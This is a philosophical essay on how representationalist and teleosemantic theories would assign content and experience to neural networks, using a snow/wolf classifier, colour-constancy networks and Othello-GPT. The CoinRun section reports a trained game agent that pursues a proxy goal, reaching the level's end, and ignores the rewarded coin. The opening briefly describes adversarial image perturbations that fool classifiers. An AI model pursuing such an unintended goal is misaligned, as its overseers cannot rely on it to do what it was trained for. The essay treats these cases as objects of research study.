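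Networks use some features that people cannot see. An *adversarial example* is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier answer wrongly. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that such alterations exploit patterns that really do distinguish the classes. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and altered each one slightly until a trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled it with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these relabelled pictures classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about what the classes look like.

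A state that responds to such a pattern might represent cats, and so misrepresent the altered dog image, or it might represent the pattern itself and be accurate. Tye's definition doesn't exclude the pattern merely because people can't see it. If the state does represent the pattern, then by representationalist standards the network's experience would present a quality that no human experience does.

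*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that a network can come to depend on shortcuts for a class because it has few examples of that class. *SpurAudio* (2026) is more helpful to a representationalist. It examined networks that learn to classify recordings from a few examples, and found that background noise mainly affected the length of the activation vector, while the sound of interest mainly affected its direction. If something similar held for pictures, one vector could have two determinate contents, with its length representing snow and its direction representing a wolf.

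### Retraining and drifting inputs

Engineers often try to remove a shortcut after training. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) mentions one method, which is to retrain only the last layer on a balanced set of pictures. For the wolf network, snow would be equally common behind both animals in this set. A unit in an earlier layer that responded to snow would respond as before. Suppose the new pictures also include white sand, and the unit responds to that too. If optimal conditions are those of the latest training, the unit has stopped representing snow, although the unit itself has not changed. If the original training counts instead, the content is stable, but it depends on pictures that may have little to do with how the network now works.

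The inputs can also change without any retraining. Suppose people gradually upload more beaches and fewer winter scenes, until sand causes half of W's occurrences and eventually all of them. If the network counts as settled wherever it is in use, W's content will eventually change from "snow" to "sand". This is the Inverted Earth problem again. According to Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, Tye gave up a purely covariational theory because he could not work out what experience would be like partway through such a change, a puzzle Chalmers also raises. Speaks (2009), in *Inverted earth*, explains that the traveller's experience can't pass through the colours in between, because its content doesn't include them at any stage.

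Bartlett thinks that even if someone solves the problem of the transition, the theory's defenders still need a positive reason to believe that her experience would change at all, and he finds none in their arguments. The same challenge applies to the network, since it is hard to believe that its experience would change only because its users had started going to the beach.

Tye's later theory avoids this by tying optimal conditions to design, so the traveller's colour experience stays the same after her move and is mistaken. Speaks asks whether Tye can extend this to an accidental duplicate who first appears on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in. The comparable network would be a copy of the weights that has only ever received input from a camera with inverted colours. The network is the easier case because the copy can plausibly inherit the original's design.

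### Design, rich covariation and a single detector

Tye's best option is therefore to say that training gives a network its design, roughly as selection does for animals, and that optimal conditions are those the training prepared it for. This makes the content stable under drift and rules out "wolf" as the snow classifier's content. It does not settle whether the content is "snow" or "pale ground" if the two always coincided in training.

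Tye could add that, where several conditions qualify, the optimal ones are those in which the state covaries most richly with the world. If "richly" means across the widest range of pictures, this rule favours "snow" over "wolf", because "snow" fits 1,000 pictures and "wolf" fits only 960. But once beach pictures are included, the rule favours "pale ground" over "snow", and it favours the exact set of pixel patterns that produce W over both, since W covaries with that set under any conditions. If "richly" means in the greatest detail, the rule favours something narrower, such as "snow photographed in daylight", provided that every snowy training picture was taken by day. Tye would need an independent reason to choose a content between these extremes.

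Even where design yields a single content, it may not be the content of the experience. Pautz imagines two people, Maxwell and Twin Maxwell, whose colour vision evolved differently in different possible worlds. They are equally fit, and both see an orange square under conditions optimal for them. But later stages of their visual systems process the signal differently, so they sort some coloured objects differently. Tye's theory implies that their experiences of the square are the same, because its surface causes both. Pautz argues that the experiences differ, since there is good evidence that such processing helps determine how colours look. Two classifiers with different random starting weights could differ in much the same way while responding to the same snow.

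Tye also describes a creature far simpler than any classifier. *Tye's Representationalism* (Gray, 2003) recounts the case. The creature has a single sense, whose receptors could respond to many kinds of physical energy, but only one kind exists where it lives. On Tye's view, its inner state therefore represents that kind, and the creature is conscious if the state can influence simple beliefs and desires. An exact duplicate lives on another planet, where several kinds of energy affect the same receptors. Tye holds that the duplicate's state represents nothing and that it has no experience. He argues that its state can't represent "this energy or that energy" because one particular kind of energy, never the disjunction, causes each occurrence of the state.

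For the wolf network, this would mean that W represents snow if all the pale ground in training was snow, and nothing if some of it was sand. A few beach photographs would be enough to remove that content and any experience that depended on it. Tye would avoid indeterminacy, but only by making experience depend on a detail of the training data that seems irrelevant to it.

Gray thinks human beings are a counterexample. A warm object heats the skin through collisions between molecules, and the sun heats it through radiation, yet the sensation of warmth can be the same. Tye might reply that both cases involve one general property, perhaps the transfer of energy to the body. The property can't be temperature, because a copper pipe and a woollen scarf at the same temperature feel different. Gray objects that if Tye may group two such different processes together, it is unclear why he may not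 also group the energies that reach the duplicate, in which case the duplicate would be conscious after all.

The same question arises about snow and sand. W can represent pale ground if it is a single property, but represents nothing if pale ground is only a disjunction. If no fact settles which it is, then it is unsettled whether the network would have an experience at all, not just what the experience would be like.

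## A game-playing agent: which function training selected

Training looked like the best way to decide which conditions are optimal for a classifier. It has a larger role in teleosemantic theories, on which a network's inner states have content only if training gave them functions, as natural selection gave functions to the toad's visual system. An agent that learns a game by trial and reward is a good test case, because animals learn in a similar way. In one well-known experiment, such an agent learned to do something other than what researchers had rewarded it for.

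### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The network's only input was the picture on the screen. Its only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the network could reach. The network still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

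An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would touch an invisible coin. The trained agent got the coin slightly more often than that. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar result from a later replication, in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Most of the agent's successes were therefore probably accidental.

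When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to go after coins anywhere.

The network had two outputs. Its *actor* gave a probability for each possible action, and its *critic* predicted how much reward was still to come. In this kind of training, the agent tries an action, and the procedure compares what follows with the critic's prediction. In its simplest form, the update to each of the actor's weights is

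change in w = η × A × ∂ log p / ∂w

Here p is the probability the actor gave to the action, η is again the step size, and A measures how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. If A is positive, the action becomes more likely in similar situations.

Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic had learned different things. They compared the critic's predictions for 950 images, with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then built levels with an end wall the agent could pass through. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it all 114 times it got there. So the actor's behaviour fits "move right", while the critic's predictions fit "reach the wall".

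*Understanding RL Vision*, an earlier study of another CoinRun agent, complicates this. It identified a feature in the network that was active for coins. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, once activated this feature, and the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98%. Yet that agent, too, ran past coins that lay elsewhere.

Suppose a CoinRun agent has a state E that becomes active when the end of the level comes into view and prompts the agent's final jump. E might represent that the coin is near, that the end is near, or that reward is near.

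### Does gradient descent give functions?

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's formula that a thing has the function of doing F if it does F and is there because it does F. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training gives networks functions in much the same way. Weights that reduce error tend to stay, as do traits that help animals survive. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is irrelevant that mutations are random and changes to weights are not, because both processes give a clear sense of what counts as normal performance.

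A critic could point to a deeper difference between training and evolution, which requires competing variants that leave different numbers of descendants. Here there is only one network, and it doesn't reproduce. Gradient descent adjusts each weight by calculating how small changes to it would affect the loss, so the alternative values never actually compete with the current one.

The CoinRun agent's training did involve competitors, though they were actions rather than networks. The agent tried different actions in similar situations, and some became more likely because they had led to the coin. A classifier doesn't try out its answers in this way, but what lowered its loss still explains why its weights are as they are. That seems enough for functions of some kind. It doesn't give every inner state a function, because some weights stay close to their random starting values and others change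 only as a side effect.

Shea thinks Wright's formula counts too many things as functions. A gas hose might keep leaking because the leak poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but leaking isn't its function in any sense that matters for representation. He replaces the formula with a list of processes that can give functions: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to an organism's survival. Since learning is on the list in its own right, anyone who accepts his account doesn't have to show that gradient descent resembles natural selection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise argues that content need not depend on biological evolution alone.

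Even if training gives E a function, it might not settle which one. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, raises this problem for Dretske's account of learned representation, on which reward puts an inner state in control of behaviour because of what the state indicates, and this becomes its content. If indicating requires a perfect correlation, real learners will rarely achieve it, but if a weaker correlation is enough, a state will indicate many things at once. CoinRun is a harder case because the coin and the end of the level were perfectly correlated in training, so even the strict requirement can't separate them. Buckner notes Dretske's own warning that, without a determinate function, one can always excuse a system's errors by changing what it is supposed to indicate. For example, the agent that runs past the coin has made no mistake if its function was to find the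 end of the level.

### Shea's theory, step by step

Shea's theory offers more ways to choose between the candidates. He begins with *robust outcome functions*, which are outcomes that a system produces in response to different inputs and in different relevant conditions. In training, the agent reached both the coin and the end across many layouts, so both outcomes qualify.

Shea then asks which outcomes were *stabilized*. An outcome is stabilized in a learner if producing it contributed directly to the learner's disposition to produce it. A robust outcome that is also stabilized is a *task function*. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help explain why it keeps reaching, but only getting the grape does so directly. Similarly, reaching the end helped the CoinRun agent only because the coin was there, so its task function was to get the coin. The function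 need not be to receive reward, though that may seem more direct still, because Shea holds that an outcome can explain a learned behaviour even if we leave open why that outcome is reinforcing.

A designer's intention can also give a system a task function, and here the answer would be the same. Shea excludes such functions from his account of where content originally comes from, because they depend on what the designer was thinking.

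The last step connects inner states to the task. A state F carries information about a condition G if, for a single reason that holds throughout some region,

P(G | F) > P(G)

or if F lowers the probability of G in the same systematic way. Such a correlation fixes content when it explains, in the right way, how the system performs its task function.

In training, the coin always lay to the agent's right. The probability of this was 1 whatever the network was doing, so no inner state could raise it. By this definition, then, the agent's tendency to run right carried no information that the coin was on the right, so on this theory it didn't represent the coin as being there. The agent may just have had a habit of running right.

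State E carries information about both the coin and the end. Suppose the end is in view in 10% of the training images and E is active in exactly those. E then raises the probability that the coin is near from 0.1 to 1, and does the same for the end. But E's correlation with the coin directly explains how a well-timed jump got the coin, while its correlation with the end explains this only if we add that the coin was there. Shea's theory therefore seems to favour "the coin is near", which would make E inaccurate when the agent reaches an end with no coin.

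This is the best case so far for a single content, but it relies heavily on the word "directly". Suppose the programmers had rewarded the agent for reaching the last stretch of ground, and had left the coin there as decoration. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar pair of rewards in one maze, where the true goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and a proxy goal gives 1 for first reaching a corner. If the coin and the last stretch of ground always coincided, the agent would get the same rewards at the same moments under either rule and, with the same random numbers, would end up with the same weights. Yet its task function would now be to reach the end, and E would represent the end.

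Shea sets consciousness aside, so he doesn't have to say what this would mean for experience, but a representationalist who borrowed his theory would. If E contributed to the agent's experience, the character of that experience would depend on a line of code that didn't affect anything the network received. The representationalist could say that the line of code doesn't matter, but then both outcomes are equally good candidates for the function, and E's content is unsettled.

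### What moving the coin reveals

The test seems to have revealed what the agent had been after all along. The researchers didn't change any weights between training and testing, so whatever made the agent run past the coin was already there. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a similar test for intention. If someone puts the coin directly in front of the usual agent, it still heads for the end, so getting the coin wasn't by itself a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places stops heading for the end, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

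Neander would treat such tests as evidence about content, because on her theory content depends on what a system responds to. For Shea, training had already fixed the function, and the test only revealed an error. The test is like giving cardboard to a toad, where everyone can agree about what triggers the behaviour and still disagree about what the toad represents.

Behaviour can also fail to show what a network is tracking. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that Langosco's team had trained in mazes with the cheese always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network, Mini's team found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activations tracked the cheese. When they replaced these activations with ones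 from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at a crucial junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. So an agent on its way to the corner may still have states that track the cheese.

Some of what an agent does in a new situation may also be an accident of how it learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced this preference to the agent having learned to detect its goal through an arbitrary colour channel. It also found that about 1 agent in 500 had learned to solve the task in an unusual way.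 When agents with the same kind of training differ like this, we can't simply infer what the training selected from their later behaviour.

The behaviour is still predictable, though. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one goal and then another. They scored how strongly each agent preferred each object. For 89.73% of the held-out pairs of objects, the scores correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, and reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. On Shea's theory both stages count as learning, so an agent could have two conflicting task functions, which he accepts can happen. But if both functions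 helped shape a single inner state, a representationalist would still need to know which one determines the experience.

### The same weights with a different past

If someone copied the trained agent's weights into a second network, both networks would go through identical states when they played the same level. Most historical theories can treat them alike. Shea allows functions to belong to a lineage as well as to an individual, and if people copied the agent because it played well, its success helps to explain why the copy exists. Millikan also lets copies inherit functions. The two networks would then have the same experiences, if any.

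Dretske's theory has the stranger result that the copy could have experiences the original lacked, if copying counts as inheritance. He ties experience to inherited functions, and the original agent learned its functions, whereas the copy received them ready-made. Dretske could avoid this result by treating training as the network's evolution, so that the original's functions count as inherited too, but he would need a reason to do so, since training looks so much like learning.

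Suppose an engineer typed in the same weights by hand. Nobody could do this for a whole network without copying, but smaller changes are possible. *Understanding RL Vision* describes editing an agent's weights to make it partly blind to buzzsaws, which raised the share of levels it lost to them from 0.37% to 12.76% and hardly affected its other skills. The unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when they were completely invisible, so the edited one could still detect many of them. On Shea's theory, a network made entirely by hand could have task functions from its designer, but not the kind that explain where content originally comes from. Dretske says that people give a speedometer its function, and he doesn't think a speedometer has experiences. If he treated the handmade network the same way, he would say it has no experiences either, even though its states exactly matched the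 trained agent's.

Engineers sometimes merge two trained networks by averaging their weights, and the merged network's function is less definite. Suppose that averaging a coin-seeking agent with an end-seeking one happened to produce the original agent's weights. No reward reinforced the merged network's own behaviour, and the two source networks have different functions. The merged network might inherit one function, both or neither, and none of these theories has an obvious rule for deciding which.

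If the matching weights arose by pure chance, the network would be a version of Swampman. Such cases usually gain content more easily on Shea's theory than on older teleosemantics, because a monkey formed by chance would gain functions as soon as it began to learn from feedback or feed itself. But engineers often fix a network's weights after training. A network formed by chance with fixed weights would never learn, and it isn't an organism that keeps itself alive, so it could play perfectly for years without gaining content from either source.

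Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, points out that what a system was trained to do is an ordinary fact about it. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also rely on such facts when they use causal history to explain what an imaginary credit-scoring network's output means. That is a reasonable way to decide what a score is about. It is harder to believe that history alone could make one of two networks in identical states experience a coin while the other experiences nothing.

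In Buckner's own forward-looking theory, a representation's content is whatever a learning system tends to track better over time as it corrects its prediction errors. If the CoinRun agent continued training with coins in varied places, its critic would wrongly predict reward at the end of the level and, by correcting that error, gradually learn to track the coin. E's content would then be the coin, and an identical network with the same future would share that content, whatever its past. But if the coin always stayed at the end, no prediction error would distinguish the two candidate contents, and if the weights never changed again, there would be no further learning to determine the content.

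Fodor's theory does not depend on a network's past or future, so it gives all these networks the same content if their inputs depend on the world in the same way. If E responds to coins only when they are beside a wall, but to walls with or without coins, the content would be the wall rather than the coin. It could equally be the pattern of pixels that a wall produces, since the network receives only pixels.

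## A colour-sorting network: surface, light or pixel

A CoinRun agent that seems to recognise walls may only be recognising the pixels that walls produce. The same doubt applies to any network that gets its input from a camera. Colour is a good example because the physics is simple enough to work through with numbers.

Suppose a brickworks trains a network to sort bricks by colour as they pass under a camera, and a state R becomes active for the red ones. Iron in the clay makes a red brick's surface reflect mainly long-wavelength light. The camera converts some of this light into pixel values, which activate R. The iron, the surface, the light and the pixel values are all causes of R, and the *distality problem* is to say which of them R represents. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* contrasts this with the dispute over whether a toad's signal represents a worm as food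 or as something long and thin. Both sides of that dispute assume that the signal is about the worm, whereas it is unclear whether R is about the brick at all.

### Working back from light to surface

The light that a surface sends back is the light falling on it multiplied by its *reflectance*, the proportion that it reflects. Suppose a red brick reflects 0.6 of the long-wavelength light that reaches it, and a brown brick reflects 0.3. If the light on the brown brick is twice as strong, both send back the same amount:

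50 × 0.6 = 30

100 × 0.3 = 30

You therefore can't tell from a sensor reading of 30 which brick is there. Measuring other wavelengths doesn't solve this, because each new reading depends on two more unknowns, the reflectance and the illumination at that wavelength. Vision scientists call this an *inverse projection problem*, in which you have to work back from an effect to its causes when different combinations of causes would have the same effect.

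Even the whole picture does not contain enough information to separate reflectance from illumination completely. Woo (2026) points out in *Albedo Drift* that multiplying every reflectance in a scene by some number and dividing the illumination by the same number would not change the photograph. The sensor loses further information about wavelengths. Balthazar explains that different mixtures of wavelengths can affect the receptors in a human eye in the same way, and a camera with three colour channels has the same limitation.

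White paper nevertheless looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room, although it sends far less light to the eye in the room. This ability to see stable surface colours under changing light is called *colour constancy*. Balthazar illustrates it with an early hypothesis that the visual system assumes the light is even and the brightest region is white. Suppose a white surface with a reflectance of 1 lies next to a grey one with a reflectance of 0.5, and the illumination is 6. They send back 6 and 3. If the illumination drops to 3, they send back 3 and 1.5, but the first is still twice the second, so the rule gives the same answer. The rule fails under uneven light. If the illumination is 3 on the white surface and 9 on the grey one, the eye receives 3 and 4.5, and the rule identifies the grey surface as white.

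Real visual systems use much better rules, but according to Balthazar the leading models also rely on some pattern in the incoming light that usually accompanies a particular surface colour.

### Networks that learned under one light or many

In *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks could learn colour constancy. They generated pictures by computer of objects floating in a room with six coloured patches on its back wall. Each object had the surface colour of one of 1,600 Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples, and the network had to identify the chip. One set of 446,400 pictures showed every chip under each of 279 natural lights. The other set was the same size but used only D65, a standard daylight. The researchers trained ten copies of a small network on each set and called them DeepCC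 and Deep65 respectively.

On new pictures of the kind each network had trained on, DeepCC was right 76% of the time and Deep65 86%, compared with 0.06% for guessing. Under four new lights, DeepCC's median accuracy across the test colours was 80%, while Deep65's was 0%.

Whether Deep65 was making mistakes under the new lights depends on what its states represent. If they represent surfaces, it was nearly always wrong. If they represent the light reaching the lens, some of its answers were more accurate than they seemed, since a grey object under a red lamp sends reddish light to the lens. Some would still be mistakes, because Deep65's errors were larger than the change of light could explain.

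In another test, the researchers cut out an object lit by one of the new lights and pasted it into a picture of the room under D65. DeepCC's median accuracy fell to 0, and its typical error was almost the same as Deep65's. DeepCC had relied on comparing the object with its surroundings, so when the two were under different lights, it attributed the colour of the light to the object. Larger networks with other designs also failed this test. The researchers expect that people would too, because nothing in the picture shows that the object is under a different light.

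*Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) compares a network directly with people. It uses data from twenty people who memorised a grey lizard in virtual reality and then, under coloured light, tried to pick it out from among five. One lizard had the same surface as the original, and choosing it counted as 100% constancy. Another sent the same light to the eye as the original had, and choosing it counted as 0%. The network estimated the reflectance at every pixel, and the researchers worked out which lizard it would have chosen. When they recoloured the rest of the scene to offset the colour of the light, constancy fell by about 74 points for people and 83 for the network. When they added coloured objects instead, it fell by 18 points for people and 51 for the network, though they warn that the network's scores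 in that condition were unreliable.

So even a network that is good at this task isn't tracking surfaces alone. Woo found the same in current networks designed to separate a photograph into surface colour and lighting. When the networks were given real photographs of the same scene under different lights, their estimates of surface colour should have stayed the same, but they changed by 0.19 to 0.44 times as much as the photographs did. Woo also warns that stability isn't enough, since a network that always produced a flat grey image would be perfectly stable. Further training for stability mostly made the networks' estimates flatter and less accurate. To represent red surfaces, R must not respond to changes in the light but must still respond to differences between bricks.

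### Why statistics alone would choose the pixels

None of this settles what R represents, because a theory of content must say which correlations matter. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, criticise theories on which a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical connection with. Some brain cells respond to faces, but their activity probably correlates more strongly with activity at an earlier stage of vision, so these theories imply that the cells represent that earlier activity rather than faces. Artiga and Sebastián call this the *wrong distality attribution problem*, and suggest that a theory must appeal to functions to avoid it.

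The objection is even stronger for a network. As with the wolf classifier, an exact set of pixel patterns matches R perfectly, and no set of bricks is likely to match it so well. An exact set of activation patterns in each layer between the pixels and R also matches R perfectly, so these theories would leave a tie between the pixels and several of the network's inner states.

Neander's theory does use functions, but it needs an extra rule here, because a visual system that evolved to respond to surfaces also evolved to respond to the light coming from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule is that if responding to one thing was a means of responding to another, and not the other way round, the state represents the second thing. The brickworks' network responded to pixels as a means of responding to surfaces, so R represents surfaces.

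Peter Schulte objected that Neander's rule can make a state represent something too far back in the causal chain. He imagined an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads that evolved to catch the red insects because they need potassium. These toads would respond to potassium by responding to red, so under the rule their visual state would represent potassium, although Neander wants such states to represent visible features. Her rule would likewise make R represent iron if the brickworks wanted iron-rich bricks.

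### Schulte's solution

Schulte's own solution, from 2018, relies on constancy. He first looks for the state's *normal cause*, which is whatever was always present when the visual system produced the state in the way that helped explain why it evolved. For the toad, an object one centimetre high can produce an image covering 2 degrees of the visual field at a distance and 32 degrees close up. The prey cells fire in both situations, so the object is always present but no single image is.

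To apply this idea to R, suppose the network learned about red bricks with a reflectance of 0.6 under illuminations of 100, 50 and 20. The surface stayed the same, but the light it reflected was 60, 30 and then 12. If R became active each time, its function can't be to respond to any one of those light values in particular.

Schulte adds two conditions to exclude the remaining candidates. The first is that a state represents its most *natural* normal cause, by which he means the least disjunctive. This excludes "60 or 30 or 12", which was also true in every case. Iron was present in every case too, and isn't disjunctive, so the second condition is that when several causes are equally natural, the state represents the most *immediate* one. The surface is closer to R in the causal chain than the iron inside the brick, so R represents the surface.

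The solution works only if the light varied while the state was acquiring its function. Balthazar illustrates this with imaginary creatures that have a capacity for constancy but whose ancestors lived under unchanging light. A surface of a given colour always sent those ancestors the same light, so both the surface and that light were present in every normal case. Their descendants might use the capacity under other lights, but this would come too late to affect the function. Balthazar regards the objection as minor, because Schulte could modify his theory or accept the result.

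This matters more for networks, because engineers choose the lighting. DeepCC was trained under varied lighting, so Schulte's theory favours surfaces as the content of its colour states. Deep65 was trained under a single colour of light, D65, so each surface always occurred together with the mixture of wavelengths it reflects under that light. Unlike Balthazar's creatures, Deep65 cannot allow for the colour of the light. According to Balthazar, Schulte counts a sensory state as a representation only if a constancy mechanism produces it, so Deep65's colour states may represent nothing. However, its objects appeared at many positions and angles, and it must have learned to ignore some of the resulting shading. If that is enough constancy, its states do represent something, but that could be either the surface or the light.

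A representationalist who accepted Schulte's theory would therefore have to say that Deep65 either has no colour experience or has one whose character is indeterminate. DeepCC, which has the same design, could have a determinate experience of surfaces.

### Is constancy the right requirement?

Garson thinks that Schulte has only rediscovered part of an older solution. In 1986, Dretske suggested that a state can represent a distant object if the creature has several ways of detecting it. A kangaroo rat might detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either would produce the same inner state. Since the state isn't specific to the sight or the sound, it must be about the snake. Constancy is only one way for different stimuli to produce the same state, and Garson sees no argument for requiring it. Schulte could reply that he is only explaining states of a single sense, such as vision, but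 Garson would still prefer the more general theory.

He also objects that the naturalness condition is ad hoc, since Schulte adds it just to exclude unwanted disjunctions. Dretske appealed instead to learning. If the rat can learn to recognise snakes by smell, and later by other signs, no fixed list of stimuli gives the content of its state. This appeal to learning seems less promising for a network whose weights no longer change. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, so there is a complete, though enormous, list of the images that activate R. On Dretske's approach, R might represent bricks during training and have no clear content afterwards.

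Garson's remaining objection is that the immediacy condition addresses a different problem, since everyone who asks whether R represents red or iron already agrees that it represents something about the brick. That seems right, but it doesn't count against the condition, because a representationalist has to solve both problems. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that Garson's criticisms are misdirected and that the alternative has a problem with changing response functions. Such a problem could arise if the rat's system responds to new things each time it learns, because its function may then change too.

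### Balthazar's challenge

Balthazar's main argument is more damaging, because it applies even when the light has varied. He returns to the rule that the brightest region is white. The white surface sent back 6 and then 3, so the amount of light from it changed, but both times that light was the brightest in view. Being the brightest is a property of the light, and it was present in every normal case, just as the white surface was. It is also closer than the surface to the visual state in the causal chain, so Schulte's immediacy condition would favour it.

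Schulte would have to say that the surface's reflectance is more natural than this relation between parts of the light. Balthazar gives two reasons to doubt this. First, "being the brightest region" isn't a disjunction, and many philosophers count some relations, such as distance, as perfectly natural. Second, reflectance is less simple than it seems. An electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's energy level and a vacant higher one, so the cause of a surface's colour is often a relation too. Surfaces can also have the same reflectance for different reasons. In some, electrons absorb part of the light, while in others tiny structures make certain wavelengths reinforce or cancel one another. If disjunctions are unnatural, reflectance may be too.

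The pasted-object test suggests that something like this is true of DeepCC. When the surface stayed the same but its relation to the surroundings changed, DeepCC's answer changed. By Neander's test for causes, its states occur in virtue of a relation in the light, not the surface. An opponent of Balthazar could point out that the relation is probably more complicated than "brightest". Covering the red patch on the wall reduced one copy's accuracy by 22% and another's by only 2.3%, so each copy seems to have learned its own complicated mixture of cues. "A surface of this colour" is a much simpler description of what they were all responding to. This gives some support to Schulte, but only if a content that is simpler for us to describe is also more natural in the sense his theory needs.

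### Surfaces that exist only in a computer

DeepCC, like many networks, learned from computer-generated images, so no actual surface caused its states during training. The program that made the images stored a list of numbers for each chip's reflectance and another for each light, and calculated the images from them. The chemistry that makes reflectance disjunctive is irrelevant to such a list, so this part of Balthazar's argument doesn't apply here, but the common cause in all the normal cases is now a stored list of numbers.

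The numbers come from measurements of real Munsell chips, so the chips are also causes, though more distant ones. Schulte's immediacy condition favours the file, if it is as natural a cause as the chips. The coin in CoinRun raises the same difficulty, because it was only a value in a program. If engineers later gave DeepCC a camera, its states might continue to represent stored numbers until further training gave them a new function. The engineers could appeal to what they meant the network to detect, but then the content would depend on their intentions, as it does for a speedometer.

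### What the network would see

For a representationalist, these candidates imply different experiences. Suppose a red brick is under the camera and R stays active as a cloud passes over. If R represents a surface, the network's experience presents a brick whose colour hasn't changed. If R represents a relation in the light, the experience presents a pattern arriving at the lens, with no brick in it. If R represents pixel values, the experience presents the state of the network's own sensor. The transparency of human experience is a reason to think that it represents surfaces, but nobody has introspective evidence of this kind about a network.

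If the character is identical to the represented quality, as Tye later held, it must differ depending on whether R represents a property of bricks or a property of light. A representationalist who accepts only supervenience could again reply that all the candidate contents go with the same character, here because R is the same inner state whichever is correct. But then the inner state seems to determine the character, which is close to the view representationalists wanted to replace.

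They might do better to consider what the network uses R for. If a robot arm relies on R to put bricks in the right bins, its success depends on the bricks, not the pixels. *Situated Neural Representations* explains how brain states represent distant things by appealing to this kind of interaction, in which a system acts on its surroundings and learns from the results. This gives a reason to think R represents something beyond the sensor, but, as with the kimu, that something may not be colour. If the arm's sorting succeeds only when customers get bricks with enough iron, R would represent iron, and the network's experience would not be of red.

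## Othello-GPT and language models: the world or the text

The brickworks' camera receives light from the bricks, but a language model trained only on text receives nothing from the things the text describes. Its states might represent those things or only patterns in the text. Some of the clearest evidence on this question comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello.

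### Reading a board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that player's colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of legal but otherwise random moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3, and the network learned to predict the next one. Its vocabulary consisted of 60 *tokens*, one for each square on the board except the four that are filled at the start. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

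The trained network's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it wasn't just memorising games, the researchers trained another copy without games that opened with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained *probes*, small separate classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. Each probe predicted whether a given square was black, white or empty. A *linear* probe, which adds up the activations with different weights for each answer, was always wrong more than 20% of the time. A nonlinear probe, which has an extra layer, was wrong 1.7% of the time at best. With an untrained network's activations, the nonlinear probe was wrong about 26% of the time.

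As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, an accurate probe doesn't prove that the network computes the board. The activations might store only the moves, while the probe learns the rules of Othello and uses them to compute the board. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc's colour changed, and checked whether the network's predictions changed to match. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top ten predictions, plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, errors averaged 2.72 without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

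### Mine, yours, black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled discs for the probes as "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" and "white". The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

Some simple arithmetic explains why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

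c = m × t

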